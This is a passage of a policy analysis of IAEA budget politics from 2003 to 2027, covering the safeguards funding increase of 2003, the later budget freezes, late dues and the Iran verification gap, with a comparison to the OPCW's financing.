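ElBaradei's warning of November 2002 became a budget request within two months. By January 2003 governments were discussing a draft in which the Secretariat proposed $272.1 million for the IAEA's programmes in 2004, a real increase of 11%. On 18 July the Board agreed to a smaller rise, spread over four years. The IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003) gives the figures in millions of dollars at 2003 prices, with price adjustments to come on top:

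| | 2003 | 2004, requested | 2004, agreed | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 89.3 | 108.5 | 100.4 | 103.7 | 106.9 | 108.7 |
| Everything else | 155.7 | 163.6 | 159.6 | 160.6 | 161.2 | 161.4 |
| Total | 245.0 | 272.1 | 260.0 | 264.3 | 268.1 | 270.1 |

The regular budget would rise by $15 million in the first year and by $25 million, or 10.2%, by 2007, with 77% of the increase going to safeguards. By 2007 the inspectorate would have almost exactly the funding the Secretariat had wanted for it in 2004. Over the four years, however, safeguards would receive about $21 million less than if members had granted the request at once.

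### What moved governments

Several nuclear crises were under way when the Board decided. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ElBaradei had just returned from Tehran, where he had pressed the government to answer open questions about its nuclear work. In the IAEA's *Statement to the Board of Governors*, he called North Korea the most immediate and serious threat to the non-proliferation system.

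Iraq had a limited effect on the 2003 budget increase. The increase included no money for the Security Council's inspections there, because extrabudgetary contributions covered them entirely. The mission that ElBaradei reported on in July had only checked a nuclear store near Tuwaitha after looting. The prewar argument over Iraq's weapons probably raised the IAEA's profile, but that effect is hard to measure.

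The Secretariat had begun asking for more money before most of these events, but the crises made its request much harder to refuse. In an essay for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Shea credits Goldschmidt, the head of safeguards, with the increase and says that convincing the Board took years.

The American position had also changed since the State Department's refusal to exempt the IAEA. When the UN cut the maximum share of dues charged to any one member from 25% to 22% in 2000, the IAEA kept its maximum at 25%, and Congress accepted this in its foreign relations act for 2003. Findlay quotes the act's statement that contributions to the IAEA "should be maintained at levels commensurate with the criticality of its mission".

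By January 2003 American diplomats were lobbying for the increase in capitals far from Vienna. The U.S. Embassy in Abuja's *Nigeria Unlikely to Offer Substantial Support for IAEA Budget Increase* reports that one delivered a letter from Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage to Nigeria's foreign ministry. The official who took it was noncommittal about the budget but warmly thanked the IAEA for training hospital and food-safety staff. The embassy expected little support because the ministry reportedly could not pay the power and telephone bills of many of its embassies.

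Britain was sympathetic too. A minister told Parliament that month that if the IAEA made a convincing case, members must make sure it had the money (Hansard). GAO later credited the United States with leading the effort, but American officials told GAO that they still wanted to restrict budget growth at other organizations, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

### The package

Ambassadors from Peru and Australia led the negotiations, and a Spanish colleague took over when the Australian left Vienna in May. They concluded early on that members would not agree on the budget alone, so they put together a package that also covered other issues. At the end, only one member had reservations about it.

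For states worried about cost, the package provided for a review of how modern, flexible and cost-effective the IAEA's safeguards methods were. The figures for 2006 and 2007 were also subject to a further decision by the Board after it had considered the review's results. ElBaradei commissioned outside evaluators and a technical review of the inspection criteria, but warned that the search for efficiency "cannot be allowed to lower our standards".

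The developing countries got several changes connected with technical cooperation. Members suspended for 2004 a charge that countries paid towards the cost of the projects they received. From 2005 the target for the voluntary technical cooperation fund would take account of changes in the regular budget, so a bigger budget would tend to raise the target. The Secretariat would look harder for donors for projects that the Board had approved but nobody had funded. States behind on their dues could have ten years to catch up instead of five.

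These terms cost the large contributors much less than the one-for-one balance would have. Other programmes got $5.7 million, or about 29 cents for each extra dollar for safeguards.

The review was less useful than its sponsors had hoped. In 2004, a group of safeguards experts found that inspection days, the IAEA's usual measure of cost, accounted for only 30% of the safeguards budget, and that efficiency was hard to judge without good cost figures. The Korean researchers had assumed the share was about three-quarters. The two figures may not cover the same things, but if the lower one is closer, cutting visits to reactors could not have saved much.

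GAO's 2005 report also concluded that the expected savings had not yet appeared. IAEA officials estimated that each day of a visit under the Additional Protocol took four days of preparation and analysis in Vienna, compared with two for an ordinary inspection. The IAEA hoped for greater savings once countries with large nuclear programmes, such as Japan and Canada, came under integrated safeguards.

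### Shielding

The package also dealt with shielding, the relief on safeguards dues that poorer members had received since 1971. The original list covered states whose income per head was below a third of the average for the ten richest members, which was most of the membership. Shielding did not affect the IAEA's income, but rich states covered the difference, so every increase in the safeguards budget cost them more. In 2004 the United States paid 28.6% of the dues for safeguards, compared with 25% for everything else, a difference of about $4 million.

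Members had decided to end shielding before the 2003 negotiations began. Under the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000), shielding would start to shrink in 2004. It would disappear after seven years for the richest of the shielded states, after 12 and 17 years for two middle groups, and after 25 years for the least developed countries. The 2003 package postponed the start to 2006 for the richest group and to 2008 for the others. It also moved any members of the Group of 77 in the richest group onto the slower schedule. Poorer states thus accepted a larger safeguards budget but would pay a reduced share of it for a few more years.

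The 2000 resolution froze each state's group for the whole period, which produced odd results as incomes changed. Greece lost its relief in 2012, during a deep depression, while Saudi Arabia, by then much richer per head, still had some. China was the largest beneficiary. According to Findlay, it saved nearly €1.8 million in 2015, while the United States paid about €2 million extra.

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows that little of the relief is left. It ended for the first three groups in 2012, 2019 and 2024 respectively, and the least developed countries will pay 88% of their normal rate in 2026. Thirty-two states still cover the remaining 12%, which must be a tiny sum because the poorest members' shares are so small.

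### What the 2003 increase covered

The IAEA used the money to hire staff and buy equipment such as unattended monitoring systems. Some of it paid for new work rather than making up old shortages. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, for example, required the work of about ten inspectors and an on-site laboratory.

ElBaradei called the new budget the first based on real needs "after a decade and a half of a preset financial ceiling". The increase almost exactly covered the $20 million shortfall he had reported in 2002, but only by 2007. The State Department's analysis, however, had put the need at around $30 million. Even after the increase, the IAEA expected donors to cover almost 11% of the cost of safeguarding material in countries with inspection agreements. The regular budget met 70% of equipment needs from 2004, and the officials responsible expected the rest to come almost entirely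 from the United States.

The increase was probably too small to make up for the growth in material. By the coverage formula, with no gain in efficiency, safeguards spending in 1996 would have bought 69% of the 1989 level of coverage, and restoring that level would have taken about 45% more money. The true gap was smaller than 45%, but members added only 22%.

Dues were again cheaper for the United States than voluntary contributions. By 2007 the increase would cost it about $7 million a year, including its share of the money for other programmes. If the same $19.4 million had come from voluntary contributions, the United States would have paid about $16 million, based on its average 83% share of the voluntary cash for safeguards from 1998 to 2004. American cash contributions to safeguards fell from $16.1 million in 2003 to $12.3 million in 2004, though they had always varied from year to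 year.

Real growth tailed off quickly. The whole budget grew by 6.1% in 2004, then by 1.7%, 1.4% and 0.8% under the agreed schedule.

### Back to a flat budget in 2008

In November 2006, shortly after North Korea's first nuclear test, Shea was optimistic that members would pay for a significant expansion of safeguards if the Director General asked. ElBaradei did ask, and according to Findlay he wanted 22% more for 2008 and 2009. Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei* describes the draft 2008 budget as nominally zero real growth with a separate category of "essential investments", so most of the increase was presumably in that category.

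ElBaradei told the Board in June 2007 that the agency's ability to do its essential work was "being chipped away" and that its laboratories were full of outdated equipment. South Africa's ambassador also warned that the budget might weaken the agency. The State Department had said publicly that the IAEA needed more money, but an American official told Arms Control Today that the urgency of ElBaradei's case was "not proven". Members refused even a 4.6% rise and approved a price adjustment of 2.8%.

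This episode suggests that a nuclear crisis is not enough to raise the budget. North Korea had tested a weapon, which was worse news than anything in early 2003. But this time the United States was not campaigning for an increase, and the IAEA was asking governments for a much larger one soon after they had finished paying for the last. The Secretariat had also justified its request better in 2003, with a document that listed each safeguards project, what it needed and how the request would meet that need.

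### The 2009 negotiation

In his last budget, for 2010 and 2011, ElBaradei asked for an 11% increase. The new US president, Barack Obama, had promised during his campaign to double the IAEA's budget in four years, which would have required growth of about 19% a year. According to World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal*, the United States was ready to accept an increase well above a reported figure of 8%. Findlay says only that it would accept more than 5%.

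Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, all US allies, were the most vocal opponents of the 2009 increase and wanted growth close to zero. Findlay reports a protest letter from ten members, including Japan, Italy, Spain and Mexico. Most of these governments were cutting or about to cut spending at home after the financial crisis. They would also have to pay most of any increase, since the United States covered only about a quarter. Japan, for instance, had paid about a fifth of the safeguards dues in 2004.

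Safeguards cost about €121 million a year, and the opponents thought the IAEA could find the money by simplifying inspections in countries it trusted. World Nuclear News pointed out that this would break the principle of treating all members of the treaty equally. The opponents had some evidence of waste and weak planning. In 2005 GAO had found that the IAEA could not reliably estimate the cost of all its safeguards work or plan its needs more than two years ahead. GAO also noted that the agency was buying business class tickets to New Mexico for up to $3,300, when economy seats averaged $1,235.

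After long negotiations that a Romanian ambassador had to rescue, the Board agreed on 2.7% real growth for 2010, plus a 2.7% price adjustment. The UN News Centre reported that the deal also included cost-cutting measures. The regular budget came to €318 million, so the real growth was worth about €8 million a year. An American spokeswoman said her government was extremely happy with the result.

Some members cared more about how the budget was divided than about the total. The Western states all wanted more for nuclear security, which had relied on donors for about 95% of its money, and they moved some of its funding into the regular budget. Developing countries had hoped for more technical cooperation and were disappointed. Since members could not agree on which of the IAEA's jobs came first, the Board set up a working group to decide. Members left the 2011 budget open, with a provisional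 figure of €354.3 million, 11% above 2010.

Both increases followed requests of about 11%, but the 2009 increase was about a quarter the size of the one in 2003. American support was necessary both times. In 2003 the United States lobbied for months, and the other large payers did not organize against the increase. In 2009 it was willing to pay more but could not persuade Germany, Britain and Japan to do the same. One large payer can hold down a budget set by consensus but cannot raise it without the others' agreement.

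### The laboratories

The most lasting result of 2009 was a fund for buildings and equipment. A commission of experts had found that the IAEA immediately needed €80 million to deal with run-down infrastructure. World Nuclear News gave this as the cost of improving the laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, which analyses nuclear material and environmental samples from inspected countries.

Years of small savings had harmed the laboratory. An outside review in 2004 found that some instruments had stood idle for up to a year because the IAEA depended on voluntary contributions for spare parts. The agency took more than two years to fill a senior post for analysing environmental samples. According to Findlay, the Seibersdorf laboratories did not meet the IAEA's own safety and security recommendations. In 2007 ElBaradei said that the agency had to rely on a very small number of outside laboratories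 to analyse environmental samples, which is awkward for an inspectorate that may have to accuse a government of cheating.

A flat budget makes this kind of neglect likely. An agency that puts off replacing an instrument saves money this year, and nobody outside notices until the instrument fails, whereas if it cuts inspections, it misses its goals the same year and has to report that to the Board. If the budget has no room for a new laboratory one year and may not grow, it will have no room the next year.

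The new Major Capital Investment Fund partly avoided this problem because it could draw on a separate part of the regular budget, donations, and unspent balances. The IAEA opened a clean laboratory for environmental samples in September 2011. In September 2013 it inaugurated a new laboratory for nuclear material, on time and within budget, and it expected to finish the last wing by the end of 2015. By then it could analyse samples much better than in 2007.

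But money remained tight. Nuclear Monitor's *IAEA seeks budget for nuclear safety* reported in 2011 that the fund was getting too little to build up a reserve and would depend on donors. The capital part of the regular budget was only €8 million in 2016, a tenth of what the experts had wanted at once. The next project, a €31 million renovation of the laboratories for farming and medical research, needed €20.6 million from donors, of which they had given €8.3 million by July 2015. Safeguards had come first in the rebuilding, and the laboratories that most interested developing countries had to wait.

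### From 2011 to 2022

Near-zero growth returned almost as fast as it had after the 2003 increase. Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009, inherited the plan for another 11% increase in 2011. Member states approved 3%, of which one percentage point covered rising prices. The increase for 2012 was 2.1%, and by Findlay's count about half of that also covered rising prices. Amano later asked for smaller increases. He requested 1.7% for 2016 and received 1.5%, and the 2017 budget returned to zero real growth.

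The United States, which had led both increases, was the strictest member on the budget in 2013. Congress had imposed automatic cuts on federal spending, and the American delegation refused even an adjustment for inflation until July. According to Findlay, this was the only time the United States was stricter than its partners in the Geneva Group.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA took on new monitoring at an estimated cost of €9.2 million a year, slightly more than the 2009 real increase had added to its regular budget. Amano left the 2016 budget unchanged and relied on donors to fund the work, which was a reasonable way to start quickly. Findlay worried that member states might later lose interest and expect the agency to absorb the cost.

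The regular budget for safeguards rose from €131.0 million in 2014 to €153.7 million in 2022, an increase of 17.3%, or 2% a year. Whether that was real growth depends on the price index:

| Change from 2014 to 2022 | Prices | Safeguards budget after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area consumer prices | about +17% | about 0% |
| Austrian consumer prices | about +22% | about −4% |

The choice of years affects this result. Euro area prices had risen only about 8% by 2021, so the regular safeguards budget probably gained some purchasing power before losing it in a single year of high inflation. Neither index tracks UN salaries, the agency's largest cost, so the true figure could be a little better or worse. But by either index, the budget had no more purchasing power in 2022 than it had eight years earlier.

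## From zero real growth to zero nominal growth at the IAEA, 2022 to 2027

The IAEA's budget had been flat in real terms, but the inflation of 2022 caused it to shrink. The Secretariat calculated that the agency needed an 11.6% increase for 2023 to keep pace with prices, and member states approved 6.6%. That was a larger nominal increase than the 5.4% they had agreed for 2010, which also included a price adjustment. But it left the agency able to buy about 4.5% less than the year before, a gap of roughly €20 million a year.

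### Savings before the freeze

The budget for 2025 followed zero real growth. Members added a price adjustment of 2.2%, or €9.5 million, which brought the regular budget to €442.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024). But the Secretariat expected energy for the laboratories and the Vienna headquarters to cost about €4.8 million a year more than before, and Grossi decided to cover the increase within that total. Every programme gave up a proportional share, including about €1.9 million from verification. This left the agency with 1.1% less in real terms for everything other than energy.

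The Secretariat found some of the money by automating office work. In 2024 and 2025 it planned to abolish the equivalent of 27.9 clerical and support posts and create 10.1 professional ones, after cutting 29.6 posts in the previous two years. These look like real savings, since inspection did not obviously suffer from the loss of clerical staff. But the savings the Secretariat identified have shrunk, from €10.7 million a year for 2022 and 2023 to about €6.8 million for 2024 and 2025 and €4.4 million for 2026 and 2027. The figures use different price years and may not count quite the same things, but the decline is consistent with an agency that had already made its easier cuts.

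### The freeze

For 2026 and 2027 the Secretariat again proposed zero real growth, with a price adjustment of 3.8% a year. During the negotiations members agreed on zero nominal growth instead, and the budget stayed at €442.1 million. The IAEA puts the reduction at €51.0 million over the two years. The sum works out as follows, in millions of euros:

| | 2026 | 2027 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
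| Regular budget with the price adjustment | 458.9 | 476.3 | 935.2 |
| Regular budget as agreed | 442.1 | 442.1 | 884.2 |
| Reduction | 16.8 | 34.2 | 51.0 |
| Of which nuclear verification | 6.5 | 13.3 | 19.8 |

The shortfall doubles in the second year because the budget is then missing two adjustments. The last row assumes that verification would have received the same 3.8% as everything else.

The €51.0 million arguably overstates the cut, because only about 2.0 points of the 3.8% were for expected inflation. The other 1.8 points corrected for earlier years, probably 2022 and 2023, when inflation was at its worst and prices rose faster than the IAEA had forecast. Without that correction, the cut would have been about €27 million. But the correction was the agency's only way to recover what it lost in those years, and members refused it along with the increase for expected inflation.

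If the adjustments for 2024 and 2025 matched actual prices, and prices rise by 2% a year in 2026 and 2027, as forecast, the regular budget will buy about 8% less in 2027 than it did in 2022. The savings that the Secretariat listed from 2024 onwards come to about 2%. To keep coverage level over those five years, the IAEA would have to become 1.7% more efficient every year, even if its workload did not grow.

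A frozen budget affects staff first. Salaries and benefits account for €324.1 million of the 2026 budget, or 74%, and Grossi has capped their share at 75%. Under a freeze, this spending can rise by less than 1% before it reaches the cap. If the UN common system raises salaries by 2%, the agency has to employ fewer people, leave posts empty for longer or exceed the cap.

The IAEA pays for retired officials' health insurance out of each year's regular budget and sets nothing aside for future costs, so these appear only in later budgets. It put the liability at €360.9 million at the end of 2022 and €409 million a year later, nearly as much as a year's regular budget. The external auditor first recommended a long-term funding plan in 2013. The agency has since slowed the growth of these costs by trimming benefits, which could make it harder to recruit.

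The 2026 freeze did not make members choose between programmes, although defenders of flat budgets say a fixed total does this. Five of the six main programmes, including verification, have the same budget in 2026 as in 2025, to the euro. The sixth, administration, gained €279,168, taken from the money for buildings and equipment. In real terms, members cut the other five by the same percentage and left the Secretariat to work out what it would stop doing.

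### What the verification budget leaves out

Verification gets €171.4 million a year, 39% of the regular budget for the agency's programmes. That covers safeguards and a few related tasks, such as checking arms control agreements when states ask and the Board approves. The table sets this beside the planned work that the IAEA lists as "unfunded" for 2026, in millions of euros:

| | Regular budget | Unfunded |
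|---|---|---|
| Carrying out safeguards | 150.1 | 33.5 |
| Other verification tasks | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| Capital investment | 1.0 | 11.1 |
| Total | 172.4 | 51.3 |

Nearly a quarter of the verification programme planned for 2026 therefore depends on extrabudgetary contributions, compared with 12% of safeguards spending in 1997. The comparison is rough, because the 1997 figure is money spent and the 2026 figure includes work the agency only hopes to fund. Still, the regular budget covers a smaller share of what the agency thinks it should be doing.

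Equipment funding is the weakest part of the budget. Assessed contributions provide €1 million for verification's capital projects in 2026, and the IAEA is seeking another €11.1 million from other sources. The agency-wide fund for buildings and equipment, which member states set up after years of neglect at the Seibersdorf laboratory, had €8.4 million to spend in 2025, including €2.1 million left over from earlier budgets. In 2026 it gets €6.0 million, with nothing left over from earlier budgets.

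The three divisions that carry out inspections receive €68.6 million of the safeguards budget. Another €25.0 million goes to instruments, €18.2 million to computing, €14.4 million to analysing information and €12.6 million to laboratory analysis. Verification will be €13.3 million short in 2027, which is more than the budget for laboratory analysis.

Meanwhile, the IAEA's work is getting harder. It has to prepare for a Japanese plant that will make reactor fuel containing plutonium, the kind of plant that needs the most inspection. Finland and Sweden will bury spent fuel in sealed canisters, and inspectors have to verify the fuel first because nobody can measure it afterward. Other operators are moving spent fuel from ponds to dry storage. The agency also keeps staff and equipment ready to return to North Korea. It lists all of these among its main challenges for the two years, along with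 "securing sustainable sources of funding".

The IAEA's published inspection counts are too coarse to show whether it is keeping up with the growth in nuclear material and facilities. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2023, and spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field. The IAEA gave the same round numbers, 3,000 and 1,300, for 2024. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, said that the amount of material and the number of facilities were still increasing. Roughly level counts alongside growing material could reflect better methods, thinner inspection or rounding.

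Integrated safeguards saves money only once the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity. According to the EU (2026), the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states by its report for 2025 and was still working on it for 63 others that had adopted an Additional Protocol. Many of the 63 probably have little nuclear material, so the savings there would be small. Ukraine is a large case, but the agency could not reach the conclusion there because war prevents it from verifying some of the material that Ukraine had declared.

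More money from donors would not add inspectors. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*, agency officials told GAO that the size of the regular budget limits the number of inspectors and that they expected the growth of nuclear power to increase demand for them.

### Accepting a second year

The draft budget for 2027 kept the freeze. When the Programme and Budget Committee discussed it in May 2026, the European Union, joined by nine other European states including Norway and Ukraine, supported the draft as it stood but argued against the freeze. The EU said that the IAEA had legal obligations under its safeguards agreements, that meeting them would probably take more money as the amount of nuclear material grew, and that consecutive freezes meant real cuts, which could not continue without affecting the agency's work.

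The EU had reason to join the consensus on the budget. A higher budget would have needed a two-thirds majority, and the 36 states behind the EU's statement are a fifth of the membership. Refusing to join could have delayed the budget without improving it. But some of the same governments had helped to make flat budgets normal. Germany and France both belonged to the Geneva Group and opposed a large increase in 2009. The EU also kept asking for further savings to offset growing demand.

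Grossi did not oppose the freeze in his foreword to the 2026–2027 budget. He noted that governments had promised to triple nuclear power capacity in the coming decades, and wrote that members would need to consider "separately" how to fund the work this would create. ElBaradei, by contrast, had told the Board in 2007 that a flat budget was eroding the agency's essential work, but members still refused him.

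### The cash runs short

Some members were behind on their dues while the membership was agreeing not to raise them. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that late payments had put the IAEA in a serious cash position. The EU (2025) replied that all its member states had paid in full for 2025 and all previous years.

The position had worsened by June 2026, when Grossi said that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. According to the EU (2026), more than half of the members, including the largest contributors, had not paid their dues for the year. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and Tilemann wrote that the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the regular budget each year, had increasingly been paying late. Japan, South Korea and Australia were paying in full and on time.

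Two late payers are enough to leave the agency short of cash. If every other member paid at the start of the year and these two paid nothing, the money would last 6.6 months, until about the third week of July. The United States has paid many of its dues late in the calendar year since the early 1980s, when it began deferring them to save money. An agency can plan around one large member that always pays in the autumn by using its reserves and the other members' dues. Planning around two is much harder, especially if nobody knows whether the money is late or not coming.

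The Secretariat has proposed raising the Working Capital Fund, the reserve that covers such gaps, to a twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. The EU supports the idea and expects to discuss the details in 2027. A reserve of one month's spending would help with ordinary delays, but would not last until the end of the year if both large payers waited until then to pay.

The same two countries were also late in paying their dues to the UN itself. China still owed about $430 million of its 2026 dues in early July, and the UN's finance chief said the organization had no cash beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026).

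The IAEA was still operating after August and its Board met in September, so it must have received some money or spent less than planned, though Carlson and Tilemann still described a financial crisis on 9 September. On 20 October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the United States was reportedly restricting money for two inspectorates that the State Department had described as advancing American security. The United States also owes dues to the chemical weapons inspectorate.

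OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of the funds that the White House budget office has released to the State Department, lists $95 million in voluntary American money for the IAEA in 2026. That doesn't prove the agency received it. The amount is not far below the yearly American dues of about €110 million, and the United States has long preferred giving voluntarily to paying dues.

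The United States has also withheld payments from the IAEA to apply political pressure. In September 1982, fifteen months after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and payments. It returned in early 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a member in full standing.

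### A frozen budget and an unpaid bill

Both kinds of pressure leave the IAEA with less money than it planned for, but the agency can do different things about them.

Unpaid dues hurt the IAEA quickly. In June 2026 it had about ten weeks of cash left, and if that had run out, it would have had to stop paying staff, including inspectors. A nominal freeze cuts the budget's real value by 2% or 3% a year, which managers can nearly always absorb by leaving a post empty or keeping an old camera for another year. Because no single year is an emergency, there is never an obvious time to object.

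A freeze also attracts less attention than a cash shortage. When cash is short, the Director General can give the date on which it will run out, newspapers print it, and everyone knows or can guess who has not paid. A freeze has no date on which anything stops. The 2026–2027 budget states the effects of the freeze, but it attributes the decision to member states in general and does not name those that asked for it.

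Members are legally obliged to pay their dues, but the only penalty for withholding them is the loss of a vote once a member is more than two years behind. A state can pay many months late every year without coming near that limit. Carlson and Tilemann think the rule has so far been enough to prevent long defaults, but it does nothing about the cost of postponing or cancelling planned work while the agency waits for payment. They call the delays bullying and worry that late payers gain undue influence over the agency's priorities.

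Withholding dues is easier to reverse than a budget freeze, because the agency recovers the money when the debtor pays. It does not recover the inspections it missed, as it found when Russia paid its 1992 dues two years late. At the UN, the rules made the financial loss from late payment permanent. The organization had to return unspent money to its members, including money it could not spend because dues had not arrived. The General Assembly suspended this rule in the summer of 2026.

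Nobody owes the IAEA the €51.0 million. Members would have to raise the 2028 budget by 7.7% on top of that year's inflation to return it to the path the Secretariat proposed. Zero real growth would not allow that increase. The 2003 agreement, the most generous of the past four decades, gave 6.1% in its first year.

If the United States and China both failed to pay for a whole year, the agency would be short by about €200 million. If members return to zero real growth in 2028 without making up the loss, the freeze will have cost the agency about the same amount by 2032. The agency could later collect the arrears, but not the money lost to the freeze.

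Frozen budgets and late dues probably make each other worse. A government that pays on time has good reason to prefer a freeze, because it would pay its share of any increase while the two largest contributors might not. An agency that has already used up its slack under a frozen budget has less to fall back on when dues are late.

### Iran

In the same period the IAEA suffered its worst loss of coverage since Iraq, but a shortage of money did not cause it. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and had decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of the month, according to the IAEA (2026). The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been hit. Fighting stopped all work in the field again in February 2026. Work resumed only around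 the beginning of June, with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power plant.

Grossi told the Board on 8 June that inspectors had not been to any of the bombed sites for almost a year (IAEA, 2026). The agency had therefore lost its unbroken record of where the material is, which it calls continuity of knowledge. The missing material includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

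A larger regular budget would not have opened those sites. Citing Iran as proof that the IAEA is underfunded repeats the mistake of blaming the budget for Iraq. Money still matters a good deal, because the inspectors who cannot enter one country still have to cover 190 others.

Iran also shows how poorly an average can measure verification. Its 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 60% amount to roughly ten significant quantities. The IAEA had more than 94,000 significant quantities under safeguards in 1996 and has far more now. Losing track of Iran's uranium therefore barely changes the share of the world's material that the agency can account for, though governments worry about it more than almost any other material under safeguards. The agency's costs may even have fallen for a while because its inspectors were not in Iran.

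A settlement with Iran would bring the IAEA new verification costs. Grossi said in June that everyone expected the agency to verify any agreement. Inspectors would have to find and measure the nuclear material again and reconstruct what had happened to it since June 2025, which would take more work than continued monitoring would have. Donors paid for the first year of monitoring under the 2015 deal, and monitoring of any new deal before 2028 would probably also have to start with donor money, because the regular budget cannot cover it.

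## Chemical weapons, patents and shipping: three other ways of setting a budget

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, also had its members' dues frozen for about a decade, but for most of that time its biggest job was coming to an end. Its inspectors check that the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy any chemical weapons they hold and do not make more. Part of its income has come from the states it inspected, under a rule that does not apply to IAEA members.

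Two UN agencies that do not inspect weapons go further. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in Geneva handles international patent and trademark applications and charges the applicants. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) in London writes safety and pollution rules for ships and bills its members largely by the size of their merchant fleets. Member states still vote on the budget in all three agencies.

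### A freeze on a shrinking job

The OPCW's Director-General drafts the budget, an Executive Council of 41 states recommends it, and the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote, adopts it. Members try for consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if they fail. The treaty ties dues to the UN scale, which members adjust for differences in membership between the two organizations (OPCW, 2025).

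At first the OPCW had the same problem as the IAEA. According to GAO, the OPCW completed only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001, froze hiring and cut its assistance to members. It expected the number of working destruction plants to grow from six to 12 by 2006. The Deputy Director-General thought the budget might have to rise by half to pay for the extra inspections.

But each of these plants had a limited stock to destroy, and inspectors stayed on site only while it was running. Eight states had declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, nearly all of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention* estimates that checking declarations, weapons facilities and the chemical industry took more than 85% of the OPCW's resources in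 1997, and later less than half.

This decline made a freeze tolerable. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* describes zero nominal growth in dues as part of the organization's budgeting. With inflation at 2% a year, a budget frozen for ten years loses 18% of its purchasing power, but coverage stays at 100% if the workload also falls by 18%. The OPCW's budget rose 11%, from about €75 million in 2010 to €82.9 million in 2026, while Dutch prices rose by more than 40%, so it has lost more than a fifth of its purchasing power.

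The budget cannot keep falling in step with the stockpile because much of the cost is fixed. Inspectors with no destruction plant left to watch can visit chemical factories instead, but the laboratory, computers and headquarters cost about the same as before. In 2021 the then Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Conference that the OPCW's programmes could not survive on zero nominal growth after "a decade of unmitigated loss of purchasing power". He said that the 2022–23 budget applied zero real growth "in a limited degree". The Trench's *OPCW* gives the vote on that budget as 102 to 12, with 18 abstentions.

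The IAEA's members would probably have settled for a smaller budget to win the support of the 12 opponents, but the OPCW's members outvoted them. Blocking an OPCW budget takes more than a third of the votes cast, and the opponents in 2021 had about a tenth. But neither a vote nor consensus ensures that members pay promptly.

### The possessor pays

Under Articles IV and V of the convention, a state that has chemical weapons, or plants for making them, must pay to destroy them. It must also pay the OPCW's costs of verifying the destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise.

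Charging states for inspections of their own destruction plants ties some of the OPCW's income to its workload. When a state opened another plant, the OPCW sent more inspectors and charged that state more. Other members had to approve the spending but did not have to pay for it. The rule also puts the cost on the states responsible for the weapons. Under the IAEA's scale, by contrast, a country with no reactors helps pay for inspections of Japan's reactors.

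The drawback is that the income disappears with the stockpiles. OPCW (2025) lists the sources of the 2026 budget:

| Source | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members' dues | 80.02 | 96.5% |
| Leftover money from 2023 | 2.59 | 3.1% |
| Payments by possessor states | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Interest and other income | 0.08 | 0.1% |

It is reasonable for possessors to stop paying when they have nothing left to inspect. But the OPCW still has to keep inspectors trained and equipped in case another stockpile turns up, and the other members pay for that.

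Possessors also pay late, and the same decision strongly urges states that are behind on these reimbursements to settle them immediately. The rule also slightly penalizes honesty, because only states that declare their stockpiles are billed. That probably deters few governments from declaring, since verifying the destruction of chemical weapons costs much less than destroying them.

The rule that charges the possessor failed worst in Syria, which could not pay. Syria joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, and other governments paid to remove and destroy the weapons it declared. A new government took over in December 2024 and told the Executive Council three months later that it also lacked the means to meet its obligations. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) quotes this statement while appealing for donations.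 Poor and unstable states are among those whose weapons most worry other governments, so under this rule others will often have to pay in the most important cases.

### New tasks on old money

As the destruction work ended, members gave the OPCW other jobs. Until June 2018 its investigators in Syria could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate of their own to say who. That month the Conference voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let them identify the attackers.

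Some of the money for this came from a "cash surplus". The OPCW can spend only the cash it has, so dues paid very late arrive after the year in which the agency could have spent them. They then count as a surplus, which members can return to themselves or use for something else. OPCW (2018) moved €677,750 of the 2016 surplus into a fund for the computer systems that the attribution work needed. The draft budget in OPCW (2019) used the 2017 surplus to start a fund for major equipment, "in the context of zero nominal growth".

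Late payments thus helped to fund new work under a frozen budget. The word "surplus" made the agency look richer than it was, and the agency has since adopted a name that mentions late payments. The money is also a poor source of funding for an inspectorate, because nobody knows in advance how much there will be, and there would be very little if every member paid on time.

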